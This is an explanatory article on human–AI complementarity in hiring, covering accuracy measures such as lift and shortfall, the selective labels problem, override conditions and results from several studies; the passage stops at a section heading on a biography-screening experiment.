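# Human–AI complementarity in hiring: when a more accurate model helps a weaker human decision-maker

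## What a hybrid hiring decision is and how it is judged

Human–AI complementarity is the idea that a person who decides with help from an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do better than either the person or the system alone. Researchers have looked for it in many kinds of decision, including medicine, lending and bail. In hiring, an employer may use a model (a program that has learned from data to score or recommend) to sort applicants and have a recruiter decide whom to interview. When the model is more accurate than the recruiter, its help usually makes the recruiter more accurate, but much less often makes the recruiter more accurate than the model alone.

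### One screening decision

A firm that wants three data analysts might receive two thousand applications. Its recruiters enter criteria such as years of experience, technical skills or a degree, and a system shortlists the applicants whose CVs match. The European Commission describes a tool of this sort in a worked example. Other systems give each applicant a score. For *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) used a Fortune 500 company's records to build one that estimated how likely each applicant was to receive and accept an offer if interviewed.

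The recruiter then opens an application with the recommendation beside it, and either accepts the recommendation or overrides it by making a different final decision. Conformity is the share of final decisions that match the recommendation, so a recruiter with 90% conformity overrides one recommendation in ten. In a study of software-engineering recruitment that Li and colleagues cite, recruiters spent a median of 31 seconds on each résumé. Applicants who pass this screening go on to interviews, and a few get offers. Firms mostly use algorithms for screening and rarely let them make the final hiring decision.

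A recruiter and a model may have different information about a candidate. The recruiter may have learned in a phone call why there is a two-year gap in the candidate's CV. The model may have been given the results of an online assessment that the recruiter never opened. Facts about a candidate that are available to only one of them are called private information.

### Lift, shortfall and complementarity

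Researchers evaluate hybrid decisions by comparing three conditions: a person deciding alone (human-only), the model deciding alone (model-only), and a person deciding after seeing the model's recommendation (hybrid).

Here is an invented example. There are 100 applications, and somebody knows which applicants are suitable. The recruiter alone gets 60 decisions right, the model alone gets 85, and the recruiter with the model's recommendation gets 70. Lift is hybrid accuracy minus human-only accuracy, so the lift is 10 points. Shortfall is model-only accuracy minus hybrid accuracy, when the model alone is better, and here it is 15 points. Recruiter and model started 25 points apart and the hybrid made up 10 of those points, which gives the share of the gap closed:

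(70 − 60) / (85 − 60) = 40%

Complementarity means that the hybrid is more accurate than both the human alone and the model alone. In this example, the hybrid would need to make more than 85 correct decisions, which would close more than 100% of the gap.

A recruiter using a model that is 85% accurate can end up only 70% accurate by overriding correct recommendations. Suppose the model makes 100 recommendations and the recruiter overrides 25, of which 5 were wrong and 20 were right. The overrides correct 5 decisions and spoil 20, leaving 85 + 5 − 20 = 70 correct decisions.

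Researchers use different terms and measures for these outcomes. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls a positive lift "human augmentation" and complementarity "synergy". This meta-analysis of 106 experiments found lift on average but no complementarity. Other researchers count errors instead of correct decisions, and ask whether the hybrid makes fewer than either the human or the model alone.

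Many real experiments have had results like those in the invented example. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed earlier studies in which a model explained its recommendations to people. Human accuracy was higher with the explanations, but in nearly every case the model would have done better alone. The table compares three of those studies with the invented example; lift and shortfall are in percentage points.

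| Task | Human-only | Model-only | Hybrid | Lift | Shortfall | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented hiring example | 60% | 85% | 70% | 10 | 15 | 40% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% | 23.5 | 12.4 | 65% |
| Predicting income category | 65% | 75% | 73% | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| Predicting nutrition | 46% | 75% | 74% | 28 | 1 | 97% |

A yes-or-no test for complementarity gives the same result for the nutrition study, where the human–AI team scored one point below the model alone, and the fake-review study, where the team scored twelve points below. This is a good reason to report all the numbers along with the test result.

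Overall accuracy also doesn't show which groups the errors affect. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of suitable candidates who get selected. If a process selects 35 of 50 suitable women and 40 of 50 suitable men, the TPR is 70% for women and 80% for men. The gender gap in TPR is the rate for women minus the rate for men, here −10 points. A gap of zero means that suitable women and men have the same chance of being selected. A hybrid can gain accuracy overall while this gap widens.

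### Why accuracy is hard to measure in hiring

All of this arithmetic depends on ground truth, the fact against which researchers score a decision. In real hiring, mostly nobody has it.

The firm never finds out how a rejected applicant would have performed. Economists call this the selective labels problem, in which outcomes exist only for people whom an earlier decision let through. If a recruiter rejects someone the model recommended, the firm cannot later check which of them was right. Li and colleagues tried three ways to work around this problem, because the company they studied had hiring outcomes only for the applicants it had interviewed.

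Among interviewed applicants, Li and colleagues found that those with high model scores were much more likely to get the job, while the human screeners' preferences had almost no relationship to who got it. They then used the outcomes of interviewed applicants to estimate what would have happened to similar people who never got an interview. They estimated that the company would hire 32% of the applicants selected by a standard predictive model, against 10% of those selected by its own screeners. The estimate fails if the screeners were acting on information missing from the data. Li and colleagues think this unlikely, since the screeners had largely the same résumé information and never dealt with the applicants. They also checked this by comparing strict and lenient screeners, to whom the company had assigned applicants at random. The strict screeners did not pick better people, as they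 should have if screeners could spot quality that the data don't capture.

Evaluation is harder when the decision-maker has private information. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) covers that case, but without further assumptions its methods can generally only narrow the answer to a range. The case matters for complementarity because private information is one of the more plausible ways for a recruiter to improve on a better model.

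Judging a hiring decision also requires a definition of a good hire. Li and colleagues used whether the company hired the person as their outcome, which reflects the company's own judgement and is weak evidence of how well the person went on to work. For the small subset of workers with performance ratings and promotion records, their models' scores tracked both measures better than the scores of a model that imitated the recruiters. This is reassuring, though they call the evidence suggestive.

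Retention is another common choice of outcome. *Learning about Markets from Models* (2026) uses data from a Mexican hiring platform whose clients want fewer new workers to leave within 90 days. These clients include a consumer goods multinational and a coffeehouse chain. The platform trains a separate model for each firm, and their predictions for the same applicants differ. So which applicants are "suitable" depends on the employer, even when employers choose the same outcome.

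Retention is also an imperfect measure of merit. People stay in jobs because they are good at them, but also because they have no other offers. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) describes a hypothetical employer that rejects applicants who are predicted to leave within a year, and whose managers read a low score as a sign of poor diligence. Accurate retention forecasts for past employees would not show that the model works for all applicants or that its scores measure diligence. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) makes the general point that a standard evaluation can approve a model that accurately predicts the proxy outcome but is wrong about the quality the employer cares about.

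*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, advises testing predictions against later job-relevant criteria rather than relying on agreement with recruiters alone. This matters even more when comparing people with models, because if accuracy is measured by agreement with recruiters, a model can never beat the recruiters who set the answers.

Experimenters therefore choose or create candidates for whom they already know the right answer. Some take a known fact, such as a person's real occupation or score on an ability test, withhold it from the people and models making the decision, and check the decisions against it. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, created résumés instead. They collected 186 job descriptions and used language models to list each job's required and preferred qualifications,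 then to write a base résumé with exactly the required ones. They removed some required qualifications to make a worse candidate and added some preferred ones to make a better candidate. They also made pairs of résumés with identical qualifications but different signals of race and gender, which a valid screener should judge equally qualified.

In each unequal pair, one candidate has everything the other has, plus something more. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, chose the better candidate in 96% of these pairs, compared with the 50% expected from picking at random. But real shortlists are full of people with the degree but not the experience, or the reverse, and this method has no right answer for them. Castleman and colleagues say that a high score is necessary but not sufficient for validity in real hiring.

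An experiment can score hiring decisions with certainty if it uses a known ground truth, such as a candidate's occupation or test score, but these measures leave out whether the person would turn up, get on with the team or stay. If the experiment also gives the human and the model the same résumé and nothing else, it removes the information that only the recruiter would have. Such an experiment can probably show fairly well what people do with a recommendation, but it may underestimate what a recruiter who has talked to the candidate could add.

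### Why a person may keep the decision

If the model gets 85% right and the recruiter 60%, why not let the model decide?

One reason is the European Union's AI Act, which classes recruitment systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires that human overseers be able to disregard, override or reverse the output and stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set 2 December 2027 as the date this requirement starts to apply to hiring systems, citing delays in technical standards and in national arrangements for enforcing the Act. Article 14 sets no target for how accurate the human and the model must be together.

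Accountability is a reason to keep a person in the decision even when no law requires it. Bansal and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the AI makes recommendations and people are accountable for the final decision. An applicant can ask a recruiter to explain a rejection and offer evidence the model didn't have, such as the reason for a career break.

The employer may also have aims that the model wasn't trained on. In Li and colleagues' data, the standard predictive model roughly tripled the share of interviewees who would end up with a job, but it cut the share who were Black or Hispanic from 9.4% to 4.2%. A firm that wants both good hires and a diverse workforce has reason not to let that model make the decision. Recruiters' overrides may not fix the problem, however. Li and colleagues also tested an algorithm that gives extra credit to applicants it is uncertain about, in order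 to learn from them. It raised the Black and Hispanic share to 24.3%, and 27% of the applicants it selected were hired, although diversity was not part of its objective. An aim missing from the model is therefore a reason for human control only if recruiters' overrides serve that aim, and someone has to check that they do.

### The dispute over the yardstick

Researchers disagree about which of these comparisons a hybrid should pass. Vaccaro and colleagues allow that lift is a useful measure where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. If the model may not decide alone, the employer's real alternative to the hybrid is the unaided recruiter. In the invented example, the hybrid makes ten more correct decisions per hundred than the unaided recruiter, so an employer in that position should use it.

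Bansal and colleagues set a stricter standard. They argue that a rational developer would deploy a human–AI team only if it adds something to the decision, and that a team that does worse than its own model adds nothing beyond what the model supplies alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that most people assume this standard without noticing. They reason that people who hear a combined system is promising take it to be better than either part, since otherwise they would use the better part.

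Much of this depends on whether model-only decisions are available, which is determined by the law and the employer rather than by accuracy. But even where they are unavailable, lift can be high when the recruiter contributes none of the judgement that was the reason for keeping a person involved. A recruiter who accepts every recommendation without reading it has a hybrid accuracy of 85%, a lift of 25 points and a shortfall of zero. A careful recruiter in the example does as well on those measures only if their overrides correct at least as many decisions as they spoil. An employer who relies on lift therefore needs to look at the overrides as well. The shortfall is also worth knowing because it shows how many correct decisions are lost by requiring a person to decide, which is 15 in every hundred in the example.

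*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) uses a stricter standard than complementarity. It compares the hybrid with whichever party did better on each case, instead of whichever did better on average. If at least one of recruiter and model was right on 93 of the 100 applications, the hybrid has to beat 93%, not 85%. Ferrario proves that a process which only picks between the human's answer and the model's cannot do this, however well it picks. For yes-or-no screening, the standard is therefore more useful as an upper limit, showing how much there was to gain from perfect choosing, than as a test for employers to pass.

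Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, doubt that complementarity should be the goal. It is a relative measure, so an inaccurate person and an inaccurate model can achieve it by being slightly more accurate together. Nobody can observe it when the decision is made, because computing it requires ground truth. And if the model is perfect, no hybrid can beat it, so a person who always defers to it does not achieve complementarity despite following a very reliable procedure.

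This comparison also leaves out cost. Ferrario and colleagues propose calculating a net gain, which is the hybrid's gain over the better party minus the product of the interaction's cost and a rate that the institution chooses. Suppose a hybrid beats its model by 2 points and the extra review takes five hours. An employer who wants at least half a point per hour would need a gain of 2.5 points, so they would judge the review not worth doing.

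Their alternative comes from reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified when a reliable process produced it. An applicant or a manager needs to know whether this recruiter, using this model in this way, is a reliable process for this job. A record of complementarity is good evidence of reliability, but it is "evidential rather than constitutive", because a process can be reliable without it or unreliable despite it. Other evidence includes whether the target is sensible, how errors fall across groups, and whether anyone trains the recruiters and monitors the results. They advise regulators not to mandate complementarity, since firms would optimise a relative score and neglect the rest.

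This seems the most sensible of the positions for hiring, though it still has the ground-truth problem. A record of complementarity is only as reliable as the outcome data behind it, and an employer who never learns how rejected applicants would have performed cannot establish that record from its own files alone.

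## When a person can add accuracy to a better model

The recruiter in the invented example made 60 correct decisions in 100 alone, and 70 with help from a model that was right 85 times. They could have got the same result without judging any recommendations, by accepting the model's recommendation on a random 40 applications and deciding the other 60 alone. They would have been as accurate as the model on the 40 and as accurate as usual on the 60, which gives 0.4 × 85 + 0.6 × 60 = 70 correct decisions.

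In general, let d be the share of applications on which the person simply follows the model, m the model's accuracy and h the person's accuracy alone. Then

hybrid accuracy = d·m + (1 − d)·h

The lift is d × (m − h), so the hybrid closes a share d of the gap, and each extra point of model accuracy adds d points to the hybrid's accuracy. A better model therefore helps this recruiter, at least while d and h stay the same (a recruiter who trusts the model may put less effort into their own judgement). But the hybrid's accuracy is a weighted average of m and h, so it can never exceed the model's.

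The random follower also overrides roughly as many right and wrong recommendations as the recruiter in the example. If the follower's errors are unrelated to the model's, the follower overrides about 26 recommendations in 100, of which about 5 were wrong and 20 were right. A lift of 10 points is therefore no evidence that a recruiter can tell good recommendations from bad ones.

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, proved a more general version of this. They divide cases into types and assign the human and the model an average loss (the size of their errors) on each type. If the hybrid puts the same weight on the human for every type, its average loss is a weighted average of the other two, so complementarity is impossible. The proof assumes that the hybrid's loss on each type lies between the human's and the model's. This assumption is reasonable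 for yes-or-no decisions, where the final answer is either the human's or the model's. It can fail when people average two numerical ratings, because one party's overestimate can cancel the other's underestimate.

### The override condition

To beat the model, a recruiter has to override the right recommendations. In a yes-or-no decision, every override either corrects an error or spoils good advice, so the sum from the invented example, 85 + 5 − 20 = 70, has a general form. Let c be the share of the model's errors that the recruiter overrides and s the share of its correct recommendations that they override:

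hybrid accuracy = m + c·(1 − m) − s·m

The hybrid beats the model when c·(1 − m) is greater than s·m. In other words, overrides must correct more errors than they introduce, so more than half of them must be right.

A good model is hard to improve on because it leaves few errors to catch and many correct recommendations that a person might wrongly override. Suppose a recruiter overrides 10% of correct recommendations. If the model is right on 85 of 100 applicants, the recruiter loses 8.5 correct decisions and has to catch more than 8.5 of the 15 errors, or about 57%, to improve on the model. If the model is right on 95, the recruiter loses 9.5 correct decisions, and catching all 5 errors would still bring accuracy to only 90.5%, below the model's 95%.

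| Model accuracy | Errors to catch, per 100 | Correct decisions lost by overriding 10% of good advice | Share of errors the person must catch to break even | Most good advice a person who catches every error can override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 6 | 15% | 67% |
| 75% | 25 | 7.5 | 30% | 33% |
| 85% | 15 | 8.5 | 57% | 18% |
| 90% | 10 | 9 | 90% | 11% |
| 95% | 5 | 9.5 | impossible | 5% |

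As a model becomes more accurate, a recruiter's overrides can go from raising accuracy to lowering it, even if the recruiter's behaviour stays the same. To break even, the recruiter must be 5.7 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one when the model is 85% accurate, and 19 times as likely when it is 95% accurate.

How often a recruiter follows the model is a poor indicator of whether they meet this condition. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a model that is right two-thirds of the time and a person who follows it two-thirds of the time. The hybrid is 100% accurate if the person overrides exactly the wrong recommendations, but 33.3% accurate if every override rejects a correct one. With an 85% accurate model that the person follows 90% of the time, the range narrows to 75% to 95%,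 still centered on the model's own accuracy.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates how often people follow a model from how well they choose when to follow it. It counts only cases where the person's own answer differs from the model's, because when the two agree, there is no way to tell which answer the person used. It then compares the person with an ideal decision-maker who follows the model equally often but in the best cases. The gap in performance between them is called "discrimination loss". The remaining loss comes from following the model too often or too rarely.

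If recruiters underestimate the model, an employer might help by showing them its accuracy on past cases. This would help much less if recruiters already know that the model is 85% accurate but can't tell which recommendations are wrong.

### How much there is to gain

If somebody always knew whether to trust the person or the model, a hybrid of the two would be wrong only when both were wrong. If the person is 72% accurate, the model is 85% accurate and their errors are independent, that happens 0.28 × 0.15 = 4.2% of the time. The hybrid's maximum accuracy is therefore about 96%, 11 points above the model's.

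Independent errors are a generous assumption when both parties judge the same CV. A candidate who writes badly about good experience may mislead the recruiter and the model alike. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give the chance that both are wrong when their errors have a correlation of ρ:

P(both wrong) = e_H·e_M + ρ·√(e_H(1 − e_H)·e_M(1 − e_M))

Here e_H and e_M are the error rates of the human and the model. For the same pair, a correlation of 0.5 between their errors raises the chance that both are wrong from 4.2% to 12.2%. The ceiling on their combined accuracy drops to about 88%, so even choosing correctly every time they disagree would gain less than 3 percentage points over the model alone.

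In practice, the choice between the two answers is imperfect, and the same authors prove that the gain can vanish before the ceiling falls to the better party's accuracy. They consider every rule that combines the two answers using only how confident each party is. Above a certain error correlation, no such rule beats the better party, because neither party tends to have strong evidence when they disagree. They checked this on 4,000 pairings of people and models that had labelled the same images. Below the threshold, the combined answers beat the better party by 4.2 points on average. Above it, the gain was 0.3 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Their simple formula for the threshold holds only when both parties are barely better than chance, so an employer with a model that is 85% accurate can't use it. It also doesn't cover discussion, in which a person might arrive at an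 answer that neither party had at the start.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) measured how much human raters could add to a model's accuracy on a varied set of tasks. The model's answer was the majority answer from 20 runs of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. The humans were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items. Combining their judgements raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points over the model alone, less than a twentieth of the 8.9 points possible.

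Showing people the model's recommendation may further reduce the accuracy they can add. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), people helped by a model made errors more like the model's. If this happens in hiring too, a recruiter who would have noticed an unsuitable candidate on their own may miss the problem after seeing a high score. To measure how much accuracy recruiters could have added, an employer would need to record some of their judgements before they see the recommendation.

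### Eight patterns of reliance

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analyses data of this kind from seven clinical studies. Clinicians gave their own diagnosis, saw the model's, and then made a final decision. Each of these three answers can be right or wrong, which makes eight possible "reliance patterns". The table lists them with the counts from one study, in which 12 radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans with help from a simulated AI system.

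| First judgement | Model | Final decision | Name of the pattern | Knee-MRI decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | detrimental reliance | 82 |
| wrong | wrong | right | beneficial under-reliance | 1 |
| wrong | right | wrong | detrimental self-reliance | 238 |
| wrong | right | right | beneficial over-reliance | 46 |
| right | wrong | wrong | detrimental over-reliance | 21 |
| right | wrong | right | beneficial self-reliance | 202 |
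| right | right | wrong | detrimental under-reliance | 11 |
| right | right | right | beneficial reliance | 947 |

They then define three conditions:

- **Human Correction:** when people stick to their own judgement against the model, they are right more often than wrong. In the table, beneficial self-reliance has to outnumber detrimental self-reliance.
- **Algorithmic Correction:** when people give up their own judgement for the model's, the switch is right more often than wrong. Beneficial over-reliance has to outnumber detrimental over-reliance.
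- **Agreement:** when the person's first judgement matches the model's answer, the final decision is that answer too.

Their Theorem 1 is that, given Agreement, complementarity occurs exactly when both Human Correction and Algorithmic Correction hold. Under Agreement, the final decision can differ from the model's only when the person stuck to their own judgement, so the hybrid beats the model if those decisions were mostly right (Human Correction). Likewise, the final decision can differ from the person's first judgement only when they switched to the model's answer, so the hybrid beats the human if those switches were mostly right (Algorithmic Correction).

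Proposition 2 covers the case where the model is more accurate than the person. Human Correction is then enough, because Algorithmic Correction follows from it. A more accurate model is right in most disagreements, so if the person was mostly right when they kept their own view, the model must have been right in most of the cases where they switched. The result therefore depends only on whether people's overrides are mostly right, as in the override condition above.

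The radiologists failed this test. Alone they were right 76% of the time, the model was right 80% of the time, and their final decisions were right 77% of the time. When they kept their own answer over the model's, they corrected an error 202 times and introduced one 238 times. They also rejected an answer they had shared with the model 12 times, which corrected one error and introduced 11. In total, their overrides corrected 203 decisions and spoiled 249, leaving them 46 correct decisions behind the model out of 1,548. The radiologist, the model or both had been right in 95% of cases, so there was a lot of room to improve on the model's 80%.

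They had some ability to tell when the model was right. They disagreed with it 507 times and switched to its answer in only 67 of those cases. They got 248 of the 507 right, compared with about 231 if they had picked the 67 switches at random, but the model alone would have got 284 right.

The table below gives the accuracies for all seven studies. Three of them come from one large project on endoscopy.

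| Study | Human-only | Model-only | Hybrid | Complementarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | no |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | no |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | no |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | no |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | yes |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | yes |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | yes |

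Complementarity appeared in three of the seven studies, and in all three the clinicians working alone were at least slightly more accurate than the model. In the other four, the model was more accurate, and all four showed lift without complementarity. Seven studies is a small sample, and five of them used simulated AI systems, but the results are what one would expect if people are only moderately good at choosing when to override a model.

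In the four failures, the clinicians lost accuracy mainly by rejecting good advice. When the model was right and they had first been wrong, they accepted its answer only 16% to 41% of the time. When the model was wrong and they had first been right, they kept their answer 85% to 91% of the time. These counts, from Campagner and colleagues, suggest a different problem from the "dominance trap" they propose, in which people working with a strong model stop correcting it. But committing to a diagnosis first may have made the clinicians stubborn, and a recruiter who sees a recommendation beside the application from the start might instead accept bad advice too readily.

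The spinal X-ray study doesn't fit Theorem 1, because the clinicians broke Agreement 26 times. In 16 cases they abandoned a correct answer that they shared with the model. In the other 10 they reached the right answer after both they and the model had been wrong, so people can evidently sometimes use a recommendation to find an answer that neither started with. Under Theorem 4, which covers such cases, complementarity occurs when the net benefit of sticking to one's own view and the net benefit of switching each exceed the net harm from going against shared answers. Here the net benefits were 36 and 33 decisions, and the net harm was 6.

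### Being better on different cases

A person can be good at overriding the model only if they are better than it on some cases. Donahue and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, complementarity is impossible if either the person or the model is at least as good as the other on every type of case. They also show how much the two must differ for complementarity to be possible.

Their example is a doctor and a model that grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. On average, the doctor is off by 0.75 grades and the model by 0.5. Patients are split equally between two types. On type A, the doctor is off by 1.15 grades and the model by 0.2, while on type B the doctor is off by 0.35 and the model by 0.8. A hybrid that gives the doctor 25% of the weight on type A and 75% on type B is off by 0.45 grades on average, which is better than the model alone.

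Now suppose the doctor and the model are more alike. The doctor is off by 1 grade on type A and 0.5 on type B, and the model by 0.35 and 0.65. Their average errors haven't changed, and the hybrid uses the same sensible weights, but its average error is now about 0.53, slightly worse than the model's 0.5. If the weights are also badly wrong, with 90% on the doctor for type A and 10% for type B, the hybrid's average error rises to 0.79, worse than the doctor or the model alone.

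For any number of types, the hybrid beats a better model when

(H − A) × (average weight on the human) < Cov(weight on the human, human's relative advantage)

H and A are the average losses of the human and the model. The relative advantage on a type of case is how far the model's loss is above its own average, minus how far the human's loss is above theirs. The left side is the loss added by listening to a less accurate person, and it is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 in both versions of the example with sensible weights. The right side measures how well the weight tracks the cases that suit the person. It is 0.175 when the human and the model are very different and 0.1 when they are more alike, so it exceeds the left side only when they are very different.

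Complementarity is possible even when the person and the model both do worse on the same type of case, as long as one does much worse than the other. For example, a recruiter and a model might both be less accurate with career changers than with other applicants, but the recruiter might still assess career changers much more accurately than the model does.

Whenever a hybrid achieves complementarity in this framework, however, it does worse than the human alone on at least one type of case. If the hybrid did better than the human on every type, the model would also have to be better than the human on every type, which would rule out complementarity. In the example, the average error for type B patients rises from 0.35 to 0.46 grades. If the types in hiring correspond to groups of applicants, an employer could raise overall accuracy while making worse decisions about one group than its recruiters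 made before.

### Why confidence is not enough

Confidence can be a poor guide to which cases suit the person. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that the obvious rule of following whichever party is more confident can fail badly, even when both the person and the model judge their own reliability perfectly.

In this invented example, a recruiter and a model both estimate how likely each of 35 applicants is to be suitable. For simplicity, every estimate is either 90% or 40%.

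| Applicants | Recruiter's probability | Model's probability | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 90% | 90% | suitable |
| 3 | 90% | 40% | unsuitable |
| 3 | 40% | 90% | unsuitable |
| 2 | 40% | 40% | suitable |

Both the recruiter and the model are calibrated: their probabilities match how often applicants are suitable. The recruiter gives 30 applicants a 90% chance of being suitable, and 27 of them (90%) are. The recruiter gives the other 5 a 40% chance, and 2 of them (40%) are. The same is true of the model. Each alone is right about 30 of the 35 applicants, or 86%.

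But if the employer follows whoever is more confident, it gets all six disagreements wrong and is right about only 27 applicants, or 77%. Averaging the two probabilities gives the same result. Both methods are less accurate than either party alone. The employer could do better with the same probabilities by following the *less* confident party in each disagreement, which would get 33 applicants right. But nobody could know this without a record of what happened when the two disagreed.

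The theorem generalises this to any yes-or-no decision scored by accuracy, where the parties have calibrated probabilities and a fixed rule turns those probabilities into a decision. Unless the rule essentially always defers to the same party, there is some situation in which it does worse than the least accurate party. No such rule can therefore guarantee complementarity, though the theorem doesn't prove that complementarity is impossible.

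The one exception is that when a calibrated party is completely certain, with a probability of 0% or 100%, it is safe to follow them whatever the other party's probability is. Even 95% is not enough, because a recruiter who is right 95% of the time when they feel that sure may be right far less often on the subset of those cases where the model disagrees. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest letting one party decide and the other override only obvious mistakes.

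A recruiter might follow the model except when they know something decisive, such as that the applicant's professional licence has lapsed. The psychologist Paul Meehl called such exceptions "broken leg" cases, after the example of a prediction that a man will go to the cinema as usual, which fails because he has just broken his leg. This rule seems sound for a recruiter working with a strong model because it keeps harmful overrides close to zero, so a few useful ones are enough for complementarity. It is hard to apply because people feel certain more often than they should.

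An employer can get around the theorem if the recruiter and the model make independent errors, or if it has data on how their answers relate to each other and to the truth. Independent errors can cancel out, as in a majority vote of many jurors, but an employer can't assume that a recruiter and a model reading the same CV will make independent errors. With enough past disagreements and known outcomes, it could learn, for example, that its recruiters are usually right about career changers and usually wrong about recent graduates. The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to a recruiter who reads the application, because they have more information than two probabilities. It applies more directly to a firm that wants a formula for combining recruiters' ratings with a model's scores.

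A firm could also have software send each application to the recruiter or the model, whichever is likely to judge it better. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the software needs estimates fine-grained enough to identify the cases where each does better, and that the estimates must be finer when the human is more expert. If the human relies on information that the system can't observe, no amount of data will make the estimates good enough. This is a difficulty in hiring, where a recruiter's private information may be the very reason to override a recommendation.

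### Information that both parties share

Recruiters can also misjudge how much a recommendation adds to what they already know. Suppose a recruiter reads a CV, likes it, and then sees a high score from a model that was given the same CV. Much of the score may rest on evidence the recruiter has already counted, even though it feels like a second opinion. Treating overlapping evidence as independent is called correlation neglect.

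Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out what it costs. In their model a person estimates a quantity, such as a candidate's ability, from their own evidence and the AI system's estimate. Three numbers describe how informative each source is: τ₀ for what everybody knows beforehand, τ_H for the person's evidence and τ_A for the AI system's. The overlap λ is the share of the system's evidence that the person already has. With T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A, the average squared error of a person who ignores the overlap is

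1/T + 2λτ_A/T²

The first term is what the error would be if the two sources were independent, and the second is the error added by their overlap. The average squared error is 1/(τ₀ + τ_H) for the person alone and 1/(τ₀ + τ_A) for the AI system alone.

The effect of improving the system depends on the overlap. The following figures assume that the person's evidence is as informative as the background knowledge. With 20% overlap, the hybrid beats both the person alone and the system alone until the system's evidence is about 3.1 times as informative as the person's. With 45% overlap, this complementarity ends at about 1.5 times. With 67% overlap, a weak system makes the person less accurate than they were alone, and complementarity exists only while the system's evidence is between 0.68 and 1.10 times as informative as theirs. Above 75% overlap, complementarity never exists, and the best choice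 switches directly from the person alone to the system alone.

A person who allowed correctly for the overlap would always do better with the system than either would alone, as long as each had some evidence that the other lacked. So in this model, complementarity fails only because people misuse the advice. Amin and colleagues conclude that if people don't learn to use advice better, a sufficiently improved system will eventually do best alone. This result is theoretical and concerns one particular mistake, and they leave measuring the overlap in real tasks to future work. But it suggests that a recruiter who has only the CV is unlikely to add accuracy to a strong system that uses the same CV, and that an hour spent talking to candidates may add more accuracy than an hour spent rereading applications.

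### When the model's quality is unknown

Most of these results assume that somebody knows how accurate the model is, but a recruiter with newly bought software usually doesn't, at least for their own vacancies. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when such a person can use a model's predictions and be sure of doing no worse than without them. They compare the result only with the person working alone, so they can guarantee lift but not complementarity.

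If the person knew exactly how the model's predictions relate to the truth, any new information in them would improve the person's estimate. Without that knowledge, the person can still be certain of improving if the predictions have at least some minimum relationship to the truth and the model's errors are not positively correlated with the person's. To get this improvement, the person starts from their own estimate, works out what they would expect the model to predict given that estimate, and then adjusts the estimate slightly upward if the actual prediction is higher or slightly downward if it is lower.

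If the errors may be positively correlated, the person can be sure of a gain only when

γ < δ × (share of the variance in the person's estimates that is noise)

where γ is the largest plausible covariance between the two parties' errors and δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the model's predictions and the truth. The more the two parties err together, the better the model or the worse the person has to be. Byun and Wilder describe this as a move towards automation, since the case for using the model then rests on the person's weakness.

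The errors of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, OpenAI models from 2025, had a correlation with those of human forecasters of 0.96 on a benchmark of forecasting questions and 0.22 on predictions of the results of 43 social science survey experiments. Other prompts told the models to correct for human errors, to argue against the obvious answer or to look for factors that others might miss. Only the prompt to argue against the obvious answer made the correlation negative, and only for the survey experiments, where it fell to −0.34. Combining the models' predictions with the human forecasts then reduced the squared error to 0.0049, from 0.0052 for the best use of the human forecasts alone.

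Forecasting survey results is very different from screening applicants, and models trained to complement recruiters might do better than models given only a new prompt. But the kind of uncertainty Byun and Wilder assume is common in hiring. A firm can easily compare its recruiters' ratings with a model's scores on thousands of applications to find out how often they disagree. Because of the selective labels problem, though, it rarely learns which was right.

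## The biography-screening experiment: lift without complementarity

Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, ran a hiring experiment using professional biographies from the web, with people's real occupations as the ground truth. (The lead author, Andi Peng, is not the Peng of the no-free-lunch theorem.) Participants tried to pick out the members of an occupation, either alone or with a model's recommendations. The two trained models were far more accurate than the participants working alone. Recommendations from either model made participants more accurate, but still much less accurate than the model itself. Surprisingly, participants did worse with the slightly more accurate model than with the other one.

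### Picking four out of eight

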